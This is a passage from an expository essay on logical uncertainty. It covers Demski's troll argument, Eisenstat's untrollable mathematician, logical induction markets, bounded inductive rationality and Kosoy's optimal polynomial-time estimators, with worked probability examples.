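Each step needs a new digit. If the reasoner later works out the first digit and learns that B is false, the first doubling disappears. This is because "not B" entails "B implies A" and has no bearing on primes. A finite set of theorems has the same total effect in any order. The troll succeeds by showing implications before the reasoner has learned the facts behind them. The argument assumes that the reasoner conditions on the theorem alone, like someone who trusts a published result without reading the proof.

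People can sensibly lower their confidence in a claim because of what it implies. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, a standard assumption about infinite sets, and people who find the conclusion incredible may trust the axiom less. But a troll can always find more implications of this kind.

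### Why the supply never runs out

A reasoner with a fast computer might know every digit that the troll could pick. Demski's theorem covers this reasoner too, under these conditions:

- The reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, and a computer can calculate these probabilities.
- The probabilities are coherent as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual system of axioms for the whole numbers, has probability 0.
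- The reasoner learns by conditioning on theorems of Peano arithmetic.

For any sentence A with probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can then choose a sequence of theorems that drives P(A) as close to 0 or 1 as the troll wants. Demski credits the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

To lower the probability of A, the troll needs a theorem C with P(C given A) of at most 1/2. Suppose no such theorem existed. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every sentence that the axioms refute would have one below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. A program could calculate the probability of any sentence given A and answer "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise, so it would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence.

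No program that always finishes can do this. If one could, a technique of Kurt Gödel's would let us write a sentence G of arithmetic that amounts to "the program answers 'no' to G". If the program answers "no", G is true and a record of the program's run proves it, so the program has answered "no" to a theorem. If it answers "yes", the record refutes G, so the program has answered "yes" to a refutable sentence. A suitable C must therefore exist. "A implies C" is also a theorem, and conditioning on it at least halves the odds on A. The same argument with "not A" in place of A gives theorems that at least double those odds. The reasoner still meets all the conditions afterwards, so the troll can repeat either step.

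If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence A, the troll can move the reasoner's probability for A up and down forever. The troll can also make the reasoner nearly certain of a sentence that somebody later refutes, so the problem is not limited to sentences like A, on which nobody will ever settle a bet.

Demski tried a variant in which the reasoner conditions on a theorem being provable instead of on the theorem itself. A troll can steer this reasoner too, though the requirements on A differ slightly.

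The troll need not be clever or malicious. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), Demski considers one that goes mechanically through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and shows that A implies each of them. If A is false, all these implications hold automatically. If A is true, they hold only if the theorems do. In the simpler setting, where the reasoner conditions on the implications themselves, this gives

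odds on A after n steps = original odds × P(y₁ and … and yₙ given A).

As n grows, the last factor shrinks to the probability, given A, that all the theorems of arithmetic are true together. For a reasoner with computable, coherent beliefs, that probability has to be 0. Otherwise a computer that drew truth values at random from those beliefs, sentence by sentence, would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. The reasoner also can't avoid the question of order by conditioning on the whole of arithmetic at once. As *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* points out, Bayes' theorem does not define that update, because the formula would divide by zero.

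Demski therefore worried mainly about mathematicians who mislead themselves by the order in which they look for proofs. In 2016, Demski did not know whether any order was safe.

### Treating a theorem as an announcement

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, found a solution that still uses conditioning. It combines a prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner starts from, with a rule about what to condition on. Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) and retold it in drawings in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018).

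We give every sentence S a positive weight μ(S), so that the weights add up to 1. We then draw sentences at random according to these weights, one after another without end, and discard any that contradicts the sentences already kept by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that we eventually keep it. We are certain to keep exactly one of S and "not S", so their probabilities add up to 1.

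So far this is a simplified version of a prior that Demski proposed earlier in *Logical Prior Probability*. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the mathematician is shown sentences. When someone proves a theorem, the mathematician conditions on that sentence being the next one shown, which is more specific than its being true.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that A, "not A", B and "not B" have equal weights, and that "B implies A" has a weight too small to matter. The troll announces "B implies A". The next of the four sentences to come up is equally likely to be any of them:

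| Next sentence | Chance | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 1, since B and the implication force A |
| not A | 1/4 | 0 |
| not B | 1/4 | 1/2 |

P(A) is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. Conditioning on the truth of the implication alone would have raised it to 2/3.

The difference becomes larger as the troll continues. As long as the announcements leave A open, "not A" could be the very next sentence, and the chance of this never falls below its weight. The same holds for A, so

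μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A).

If "not A" has a weight of 1/100, no number of implications can raise P(A) above 0.99. The troll pushes the first reasoner's P(A) above 0.99 with the seventh implication.

The limits alone would let beliefs swing between them forever, but Eisenstat also proved that the beliefs settle down. Suppose A has a weight of 1/1,000 and nobody ever proves or refutes it. We can choose a finite group of sentences large enough that everything outside it weighs less than 1/100,000 in total. In the imagined sequence, a sentence from outside the group has at most about a 1% chance of coming up before A. The sentences in the group have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so at some point announcements stop ruling out any more of those combinations. From then on, a new theorem can matter only by linking A to sentences outside the group, and those will almost always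 come up too late to affect A. By choosing a larger group, we can make the remaining movement as small as we like.

The mathematician's final beliefs depend on which sentences they eventually hear, not on the order. If those sentences include every theorem of arithmetic, the final beliefs are fully coherent with arithmetic. A computer can calculate the probabilities at any stage to any accuracy we choose.

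### What the mathematician gives up

The limits on P(A) are weak for most sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 1/100. The troll can still cause large swings in the probabilities of all the others before they settle, as a reader of the illustrated version objected. Choosing the weights well would protect a short list of important conjectures, but arithmetic contains infinite families of sentences that seem equally important.

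The mathematician also never learns what the troll is doing. After a thousand implications that all favour A, it still expects the next sentence to come from the original weights. One commenter on the illustrated version called this way of escaping the troll "a bit cheaty".

The rule against contradictions is also demanding. Appel (2018) notes in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that it rules out doubt about long combinations of "and", "or" and "not" that would take an enormous time to check, though people plainly have such doubts. Eisenstat's mathematician has to be certain of Peirce's law from the start, as in Garber's theory.

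Appel tried to let the mathematician learn by modifying the prior to also draw programs at random. Each program must accept or reject a proposed next sentence within a time limit. The prior discards programs that reject earlier announcements and uses the rest to help predict the next one, so the mathematician could come to trust a machine whose outputs had so far been true. But Appel noticed that a good rule can reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation. The prior would then assign a probability near 1 to the rule failing, even though it had always held before.

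Demski still considered logical inductors, which adjust prices through trading instead of conditioning, the best available account of logical uncertainty. But Eisenstat's prior shows that conditioning on theorems need not lead to endless oscillation. Whether Demski and Garrabrant's general complaint about conditioning on one theorem after another holds therefore depends on what the reasoner takes the evidence to be.

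### Deduction or selection

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the trolled reasoner's real mistake was to ignore where its information came from. A person shown a handful of balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions about the colours in the pit depending on whether a friend picked the balls at random or looked for blue ones. Researchers know this mistake well from empirical work. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues built a Bayesian model of listeners who are on guard against selective truth-telling. They give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

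The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* has an example whose numbers match the troll's. A coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, but we don't know which side. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so a naive listener raises the probability that it does from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails. The odds that the coin favours heads are then 2³ to 2⁷, or 1:16, which is a probability of only 1/17.

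The same correction works against the troll who uses digits of pi. Suppose the reasoner knows that the troll looks up a digit and then puts the false answer in front of "implies A". If the reasoner sees "if this digit is odd, the twin prime conjecture holds", it can conclude that the digit is even. P(A) stays at 1/2, because the troll would have shown the same sentence if the conjecture were false, so the reasoner learns nothing about primes.

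So the error in this case came from ignoring the selection, and a theory of learning from observation already explains how to correct it. But the correction doesn't work in general, because the reasoner cannot learn some simple methods of selection. Suppose it watches someone list all the theorems of arithmetic in a mechanical order, and it takes whatever the lister announces to be true. If it could learn this method, then after enough correct predictions it would be more than 50% confident that it had identified the listing program. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2, because the program will eventually announce it, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. The reasoner's beliefs would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

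Demski observes in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* that the reasoner may have far more computing power than the troll and still be unable to predict it. The reasoner's beliefs can't be computable and coherent while also becoming confident of every consistent pattern. This problem doesn't arise with the coin, where the listener can easily entertain the hypothesis that the reporter mentions only heads. This difference is the best support the case gives the separate view.

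A defender of the unified view can reply that the trouble comes from using one set of beliefs both to predict which sentence the lister will print next and to judge whether the sentences are true. A program that only makes the predictions can learn the order without difficulty. By Kosoy's standard it loses nothing, unless its rewards depend on sentences that the lister has not yet reached. That exception matters, because people often consult mathematics in order to act on a claim before anyone has proved it.

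Demski also came to doubt that a reasoner should respond to proofs by conditioning in the first place. The original argument had been that a planner whose later beliefs did not match its present conditional probabilities would disagree with its later self about which plans were good. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), Demski replaced this with a weaker requirement, that the planner should defer to its later self:

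P(X given that my later probability for X will be p) = p.

If the planner knows exactly how its later self will respond to each proof, this amounts to conditioning. But the later self may respond to a proof with a long calculation that the planner cannot yet carry out. The planner can trust the result, as we trust a calculator, even if none of its current conditional probabilities match that result. So there is much less reason to insist on conditioning when the evidence is a proof.

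### Supposing that P = NP

So far the reasoner has conditioned only on theorems. A mathematician may also want to know how likely something is if P = NP, though P = NP may contradict the axioms. Maier (2026) reported in late November, in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, that whether P = NP was still an open question and that most researchers believe P ≠ NP. If the axioms refute P = NP, a logically omniscient reasoner gives it probability 0 and so cannot condition on it.

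Eisenstat's mathematician can condition on "P = NP" even if it is refutable, because the logic of "and", "or" and "not" treats it as a single unit with no contradiction inside it. The mathematician keeps the imagined sequences in which it appears and rescales their probabilities. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* notes, for a related prior, that this differs from adding P = NP to the axioms and deducing whatever follows. If P = NP is refutable, the enlarged set of axioms proves every sentence, including that 1 + 1 = 3.

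We can give the conditional probability a meaning by reading it as the price of a bet that is void if P ≠ NP. People already reason this way. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that bank transactions and nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved the P versus NP problem, a danger that arises only if P = NP. If P ≠ NP, then "P = NP implies that the codes fail" and "P = NP implies that the codes are safe" are both true, because both start from a falsehood, yet a cryptographer would pay much more for the bet that the codes fail.

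If P ≠ NP, all these bets will be void, and nobody will find out whether the prices were sensible. The same is true of bets conditional on a covered coin having landed heads, if it landed tails. But a bettor can check the coin prices against other coins. P = NP has only one answer, so the bettor would have to decide which other conjectures are similar enough to learn from.

A recent result provides a natural comparison. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, specialists had seen it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the more famous problem. Suppose a mathematician had previously given these probabilities:

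| | P ≠ NP | P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| VP = VNP | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The proof removes the bottom row, and the probability of P ≠ NP rises from 0.88 to 0.85/0.92, or about 0.92. If the axioms settle both questions, only one of the four cases was consistent, but the mathematician still needed the other three to assign probabilities, much as Hacking's bettor needed ten possible digits.

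Once the table exists, the update is ordinary conditioning. The hard part is justifying the 0.85 and the 0.07. Under Eisenstat's prior, these numbers would come from the weights of sentences and the logic of "and", "or" and "not", in which the two conjectures are unrelated symbols until somebody announces a theorem connecting them. A mathematician gets the numbers from experience of how similar conjectures have turned out.

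## Market prices for mathematical sentences

Eisenstat's mathematician avoids endless swings in belief by choosing carefully what to condition on, whereas a logical inductor avoids them because a trader could profit from them. Logical induction is the most developed theory to come out of the view that logical uncertainty needs its own theory, so it is a good case for testing how much such a theory depends on logic.

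### Prices, traders and theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market maker who quotes a price between $0 and $1 every day for each sentence of a formal language and must buy or sell at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. A deductive process runs alongside the market and lists more theorems each day. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

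In this theory, a world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences. The worlds that remain on day n make every theorem listed by then true and respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Many of them contradict the axioms in ways that the list does not yet show, so they resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds.

A trader is a program that takes the history of prices and outputs how many shares to buy or sell. It must run in polynomial time, so the number of steps on day n may grow like n² or n¹⁰ but not like 2ⁿ. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change, because otherwise there might be no safe price to quote. For example, a trader could buy shares in the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell them otherwise, and it would profit at every price. If its orders must change smoothly, there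 is a price between buying and selling at which it does neither.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, measured in the remaining worlds, can rise without limit but never falls below some fixed amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem first appears on the list on day 20, then on day 19 the trader's 19 shares are still worthless in at least one remaining world, where it has lost $9.50. From day 20, every share is worth $1 in all the remaining worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

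A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices for any deductive process. Roughly, their algorithm merges more and more traders into one, limits their budgets, and searches each day for prices at which the merged trader would neither buy nor sell.

Traders can profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process then lists "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if the axioms can't prove or refute either sentence on its own.

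### One digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that applies to the sentences "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If no trader can find a pattern in these digits in the time allowed, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price kept falling below 9 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at that price, waiting for each to settle before buying the next. About a tenth of these shares would be worth $1, because the trader's way of choosing them could not select 7s unusually often or rarely. The trader would be paying less than 9 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average, so its profits would grow forever. A trader could profit in the same way by selling if the price kept rising above 11 cents.

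The theorem sets no date by which prices must be good, so suppose they are good by day 30. The sentence for n = 30 then has a price of about 10 cents. The sentences for the other nine possible digits have about the same price, so the ten prices add up to about $1. Suppose also that computing the digit takes 10³⁰ steps and that writing the calculation out as a proof takes 10³⁰ characters. A trader that may take n² steps on day n can finish the calculation by about day 10¹⁵. From then on, the price of the original sentence should be close to $1 if the digit is a 7 and close to zero otherwise. The deductive process does not list the answer until about day 10³⁰.

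The market can get this far ahead because, by another theorem, if a program can write out a series of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who starts to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

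In this example, the 10-cent price comes from a frequency, and the later price change comes from a calculation. The deductive process provides the correct answers, but very late.

### Relations and frequencies

Before logical induction, MIRI's researchers had solved two parts of the problem separately. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, worked on relations between claims. Earlier algorithms produced probabilities that became coherent in the limit, but this is a weak requirement. It lets a predictor say anything at all about a program's output until it has run the program. Their definition therefore adds a kind of deadline. It applies to any series of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, and looks at the probability of the nth sentence at stage n:

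- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in a series provably implies the next, the probabilities settle on a limit.
- If it is provable for every n that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, their probabilities approach a total of 1.

Other relations follow from these. Suppose that Aₙ and Bₙ are provably equivalent. Exactly one of Aₙ, "not Aₙ" and a contradiction is true, so their probabilities approach a total of 1. The same holds for Bₙ, "not Aₙ" and a contradiction. Subtracting one total from the other shows that P(Aₙ) − P(Bₙ) approaches 0, even if the proofs of equivalence grow in length much faster than n. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can satisfy this definition without giving a probability of 10% to a remote digit of pi being a 7.

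Empirical claims can be related in this way too. Exactly one horse wins a race, and a bookmaker's prices should reflect that before the start. Mathematics is unusual in how often a proof connects two claims without settling either. Empirical evidence, such as a camera recording, usually establishes particular facts, but a witness can know that one of two brothers took the car without knowing which.

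*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) deals with frequencies. Its learner predicts a series of outcomes and finds out the answers later. Most earlier research on this problem assumed a limit on the delay. There is no limit when a learner predicts computations too large to run, because it always faces larger ones than any it has seen finish.

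To show why this is hard, they replaced the computations with coin tosses. The forecasters predict the first toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. A sensible forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and loses 1/4 per prediction. A gambler always gives heads a probability of 1, and loses nothing per prediction if the toss is heads and 1 if it is tails. After three tosses and 111 predictions, the sensible forecaster has lost 27.75. If the third toss was heads, the gambler has lost at most 11. The next thousand predictions can reverse their positions, and the lead keeps changing forever, so total scores never show who is better.

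The solution is to score a prediction only if the forecasters made it after seeing the result of the last scored prediction. Each toss then counts at most once, and the gambler soon falls behind. If some forecaster on the learner's list makes the best possible predictions for part of the series, the learner's predictions for that part converge to them. The guarantee on how long this takes is very weak.

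Nothing in this work is specific to logic. Garrabrant and colleagues used coins because it was unclear what the "correct" probability would be for a fact that the learner could in principle compute. *Logical Induction* answers that 10% is the right probability that a digit is a 7 if no trader with limited time can pick out digits that are 7s more or less often than that. This answer depends on computing power, and Garrabrant and colleagues remark that real tosses of a weighted coin would almost certainly pass the same test. MIRI explains in a footnote to its announcement that researchers call the uncertainty "logical" mainly for historical reasons. They wanted agents to reason about software, and sentences of logic can express claims about software.

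MIRI's announcement left open whether one algorithm could handle both logical relations and frequencies. Logical induction, which followed later that year, handles both because its traders don't have to predict anything. A trader who sees A at 40 cents and "not not A" at 45 cents can buy the first and sell the second without knowing what A is about.

### Replacing the theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework needs only three things: basic claims that can be true or false, a language for combining them with "and", "or" and "not", and a process that asserts such combinations over time. A weather station's records, which show each day whether it rained at each of many sites, could therefore replace the list of theorems, so the theory does not seem to depend on the claims being mathematical. In either case, the algorithm has no access to what the sentences mean. Its input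 amounts to a list such as "number 8,517 is false" and "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true".

Most of the main results still hold after the change. Prices still settle down, because a trader could profit by buying at 40 cents and selling at 60 every time a price swung between the two. If it rains at a site on 30% of days in no detectable pattern, the price of rain there still approaches 30 cents. If a fast program can predict the records, prices still reflect its predictions before the records arrive. One formal gap is that a deductive process has to be something a program could generate, and the weather may not be. Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor could take in a random bit each day, but they defer the details.

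The axioms of arithmetic can serve as evidence for a market whose deductive process contains no arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we condition the market's prices on a growing list of these axioms, adding one each day, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for arithmetic. By contrast, a troll could steer the beliefs of the mathematician in Demski's theorem forever by supplying theorems one at a time. That mathematician changed its beliefs only by conditioning, while the market's underlying prices also respond to trading.

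Some results do need more than weather records. For example, the market comes to give high prices to sentences saying that no short proof derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic, where "short" can mean any length that a program can calculate from the date. Its prices for sentences about its own prices also become accurate. These results need a language that can describe computations and a source of facts about them. A computer that ran programs and printed their outputs could supply single cases, but not general statements such as "this program never halts".

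The worlds also still have the rules for "and", "or" and "not" built in. If we removed those too, "A or B" would be just another label. Traders could still learn from settled cases that "A or B" is true whenever A is. But the trader who paid $5 for shares in A and B would lose its guaranteed profit, because some remaining worlds would make "A or B" true and both A and B false. If nobody ever settled A or B individually, nothing would rule those worlds out. This suggests that the built-in logic matters most for claims that are related to one another but that nobody settles individually. Mathematics has many such claims, but the case of the two brothers may also remain unsolved.

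Arithmetic also differs in that no program can compute how long prices will take to settle. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that fell outside some margin after that margin's day. One search would always succeed, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, so no program can compute these days. The argument doesn't apply to weather records that settle every question by the next morning. This difficulty therefore comes from logic, but it limits what a theory of logical uncertainty can guarantee and does not supply a principle that learning theory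 lacks.

The lack of deadlines is a serious weakness in practice. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation it needs. Kosoy also has four complaints. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

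### Predicting any sequence

Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor is the standard ideal of empirical prediction. It combines the predictions of every program that might be producing a sequence of 0s and 1s, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, but it predicts about as well as any computable predictor. M(s) denotes the probability it gives to the sequence starting with the string s.

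To compare a logical inductor with this predictor, Garrabrant and colleagues add new basic claims b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms are silent. They could stand for the readings of a light sensor. The string 01101 then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". Write P(s) for the price on which the market finally settles for the sentence that corresponds to s. There is a constant C greater than 0 such that, for every string s,

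P(s) ≥ C × M(s).

If C were 1/1,000, the market's probability for the actual readings would always be at least a thousandth of the universal predictor's. That gap is small for a long sequence. Treating just ten predictable readings as coin tosses would lower a forecaster's probability by about the same factor, whereas this limit applies to the whole sequence, even if it has a billion readings.

The inequality does not hold in the other direction for any constant. Some sequences of 0s and 1s assign a truth value to every sentence of arithmetic consistently with the axioms. The market gives the set of these sequences a positive probability, but the universal predictor must give it probability zero, for the same reason as the reasoner that Demski's troll steered. This is also an obstacle to building a logical inductor by conditioning the universal predictor on the axioms of arithmetic. The probability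 that all the axioms are true together shrinks to zero, so the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

These results support the separate view less than they seem to. Taken at face value, they make empirical prediction a special case of logical induction, in which the axioms have no bearing on the question, so a theory of logical uncertainty would cover both kinds. But the results concern the prices at the end of an infinite process. Solomonoff's predictor also has no limit on its computing time, so its failure with arithmetic is little evidence about a theory of learning under limited computation. The market is itself a learner, since it gives more influence to traders who have done well, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their method a "Solomonoff-style approach".

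### Bettors who promise rewards

If the competition between traders produces most of the results, a theory might be able to keep it and drop the sentences, the worlds and the list of theorems. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops such a theory. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each, it chooses from a few options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

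The agent takes advice from a collection of hypotheses, which we can think of as bettors. In each round a bettor recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a bettor promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence for turning it down. The agent has to keep testing the bettor by following its recommendations. The bettor's record, which is the sum of the rewards minus the promises in these tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent turns it down.

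Suppose in round t the agent can take either a sure sum, which varies from round to round, or a ticket that pays $1 if the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi is 1. One bettor always recommends the sure sum and promises that amount. Its record stays at zero, so the agent can turn it down only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure sum. Another bettor always recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. If nobody can predict the digits in the time available, the ticket pays 50 cents on average, and the bettor's record rises by about a cent per test. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 49 cents. Bettors who promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on raise this minimum to 50 cents.

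The agent's estimates must now be at least 50 cents or the sure sum, whichever is larger, and on average it must earn what it estimates. It can do this only by taking the ticket in nearly every round where the sure sum is below 50 cents, and the sure sum in nearly every round where it is above 50 cents. The agent therefore treats the digit as an even bet, although the theory contains no sentences about pi and no probabilities for them.

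Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each bettor bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A bettor who promises 60 cents for the ticket loses about 10 cents every time it wins, and soon cannot afford to bid. The agent also gives bettors small allowances, for example 1/(n × i²) to bettor number i in round n. Every bettor's allowances add up to infinity over time, so no bettor is permanently unable to bid. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the allowances do not distort the agent's estimates in the long run. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its bettors, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same limit would not be enough, except in trivial cases.

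The paper proves two main results about the agent's rewards. First, if a fast program can always find an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. So nobody can keep taking money from an agent that can always decline to trade. Second, if an option's payoffs have a known average and no pattern that the agent could compute, the agent will earn at least that average. Fair coin flips almost certainly meet this condition, and the digits of pi appear to. The same theorem therefore covers both, as the unified view predicts.

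The theory also handles a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose A would prefer B, and one that knew it would choose B would prefer A, so no agent can both know its choice and choose the best option. The boundedly rational agent learns to take A, because a bettor who promises 50 cents for A always keeps the promise. Two such agents can also settle into cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

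These guarantees concern the long run, so an agent that meets the conditions may at first bet foolishly on digits of pi. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the odds at which to bet on a particular conjecture, such as Goldbach's (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

A logical inductor's prices for A, B and "A or B" eventually become consistent with one another, even if nobody ever settles A or B. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory does not require this of its agent's estimates, and they list as an open question whether a modified criterion could. By Kosoy's standard, this matters only if the agent loses rewards as a result, and it might. Suppose the agent has to choose an encryption method this year. At least one of two unproved conjectures is known to be true, and either would make a particular method safe. A bettor could recommend the method on these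 grounds, but the agent has reason to trust that bettor only if its promises have held up in earlier choices.

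## Estimating the output of a function too costly to run

Encryption often protects a secret from people who have enough information to work it out but not enough time. Their uncertainty is logical because they know the function but not its output, though it involves no axioms or formal proofs. Someone can try to guess the output by learning from examples of the function's other outputs or by studying how the function is built. If studying its structure can improve guesses in ways that examples can't, a theory of learning from observation doesn't fully cover this kind of uncertainty.

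*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives an everyday example. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. Around a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, so the chance starts at about 6.3%. The plate's number is odd, which doubles the chance. It is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. This gives about 24% (Kosoy's rougher arithmetic gives 22%), and the bet is worth taking at anything above 1/11. The bet loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28,099.

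### A bit that no fast program can predict

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since a computer can multiply them quickly but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. More precisely, a fast program can calculate f(x) from x, but any fast program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Fast" means polynomial time, as it did for the traders in the market. "Negligible" means shrinking faster than 1/k, 1/k² or 1 over any other fixed power of k, as the length k of x grows. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

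Even if a function f is hard to reverse, some features of x might be easy to guess from f(x). A hard-core bit is easy to calculate from x, but no fast program given f(x) can guess it correctly noticeably more than half the time. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 how to get one from any one-way function. We draw a second random string y, as long as x, and publish f(x) and y. The bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. For example, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, y has 1s in the second and third positions, where x has a 0 and a 1, so the bit is 1.

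We could use a program that always guessed this bit correctly to find x. With y = 1000 it would return the first bit of x, with y = 0100 the second, and so on. Goldreich and Levin proved that a program that guessed only slightly better than chance would also be enough, because we could combine its answers for many related choices of y.

If we score predictions of the bit by squared error, always predicting 1/2 gives an error of 1/4. Suppose a fast program had an average error of 0.24. We could turn each of its predictions into a guess by guessing 1 with the predicted probability. The chance of a wrong guess is the average distance between the prediction and the bit, which is at most √0.24, or about 0.49. The guesses would then be right at least 51% of the time, but no fast program can guess a hard-core bit that reliably. Kosoy concludes that no fast program can beat always predicting 1/2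 by more than a negligible amount.

If no two inputs give the same f(x), then f(x) and y completely determine the bit. More observation would not help, and neither would solved examples, because anyone can already make as many as they like by choosing x and y and calculating f(x) and the bit. The probability of 1/2 comes only from a limit on computing time, and a fair coin gets the same probability under the same score. If one-way functions exist, this is a very clear example in support of the unified view.

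### The best estimate within a time limit

Kosoy generalises the example. We need a set of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the questions of that size. Write a(x) for the correct answer to question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A fast program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other fast program Q,

E[(P(x) − a(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − a(x))²] + ε(k),

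where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) is negligible.

The definition adapts conditional expectation from ordinary probability. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells us only whether the result is even. The conditional expectation is 4 for an even roll, the average of 2, 4 and 6, and 3 for an odd one. Guessing these averages gives the smallest average squared error of any rule that uses only this information. Kosoy also requires the smallest error, but limits the time a rule can take to compute its guess instead of the information it can use.

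Much of probability theory still applies to optimal estimators. If a fast program could detect when P's estimates were too low, we could raise them slightly in those cases and reduce the error, so no fast program can predict an optimal estimator's errors. The estimates are therefore well calibrated. If P gives 60 questions a probability between 70% and 80%, the answer should be yes to roughly 42 to 48 of them, though the guarantee holds only for large groups. The estimates for mutually exclusive claims add up to the estimate for the claim that one of them is true. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate for A among the questions where B holds.

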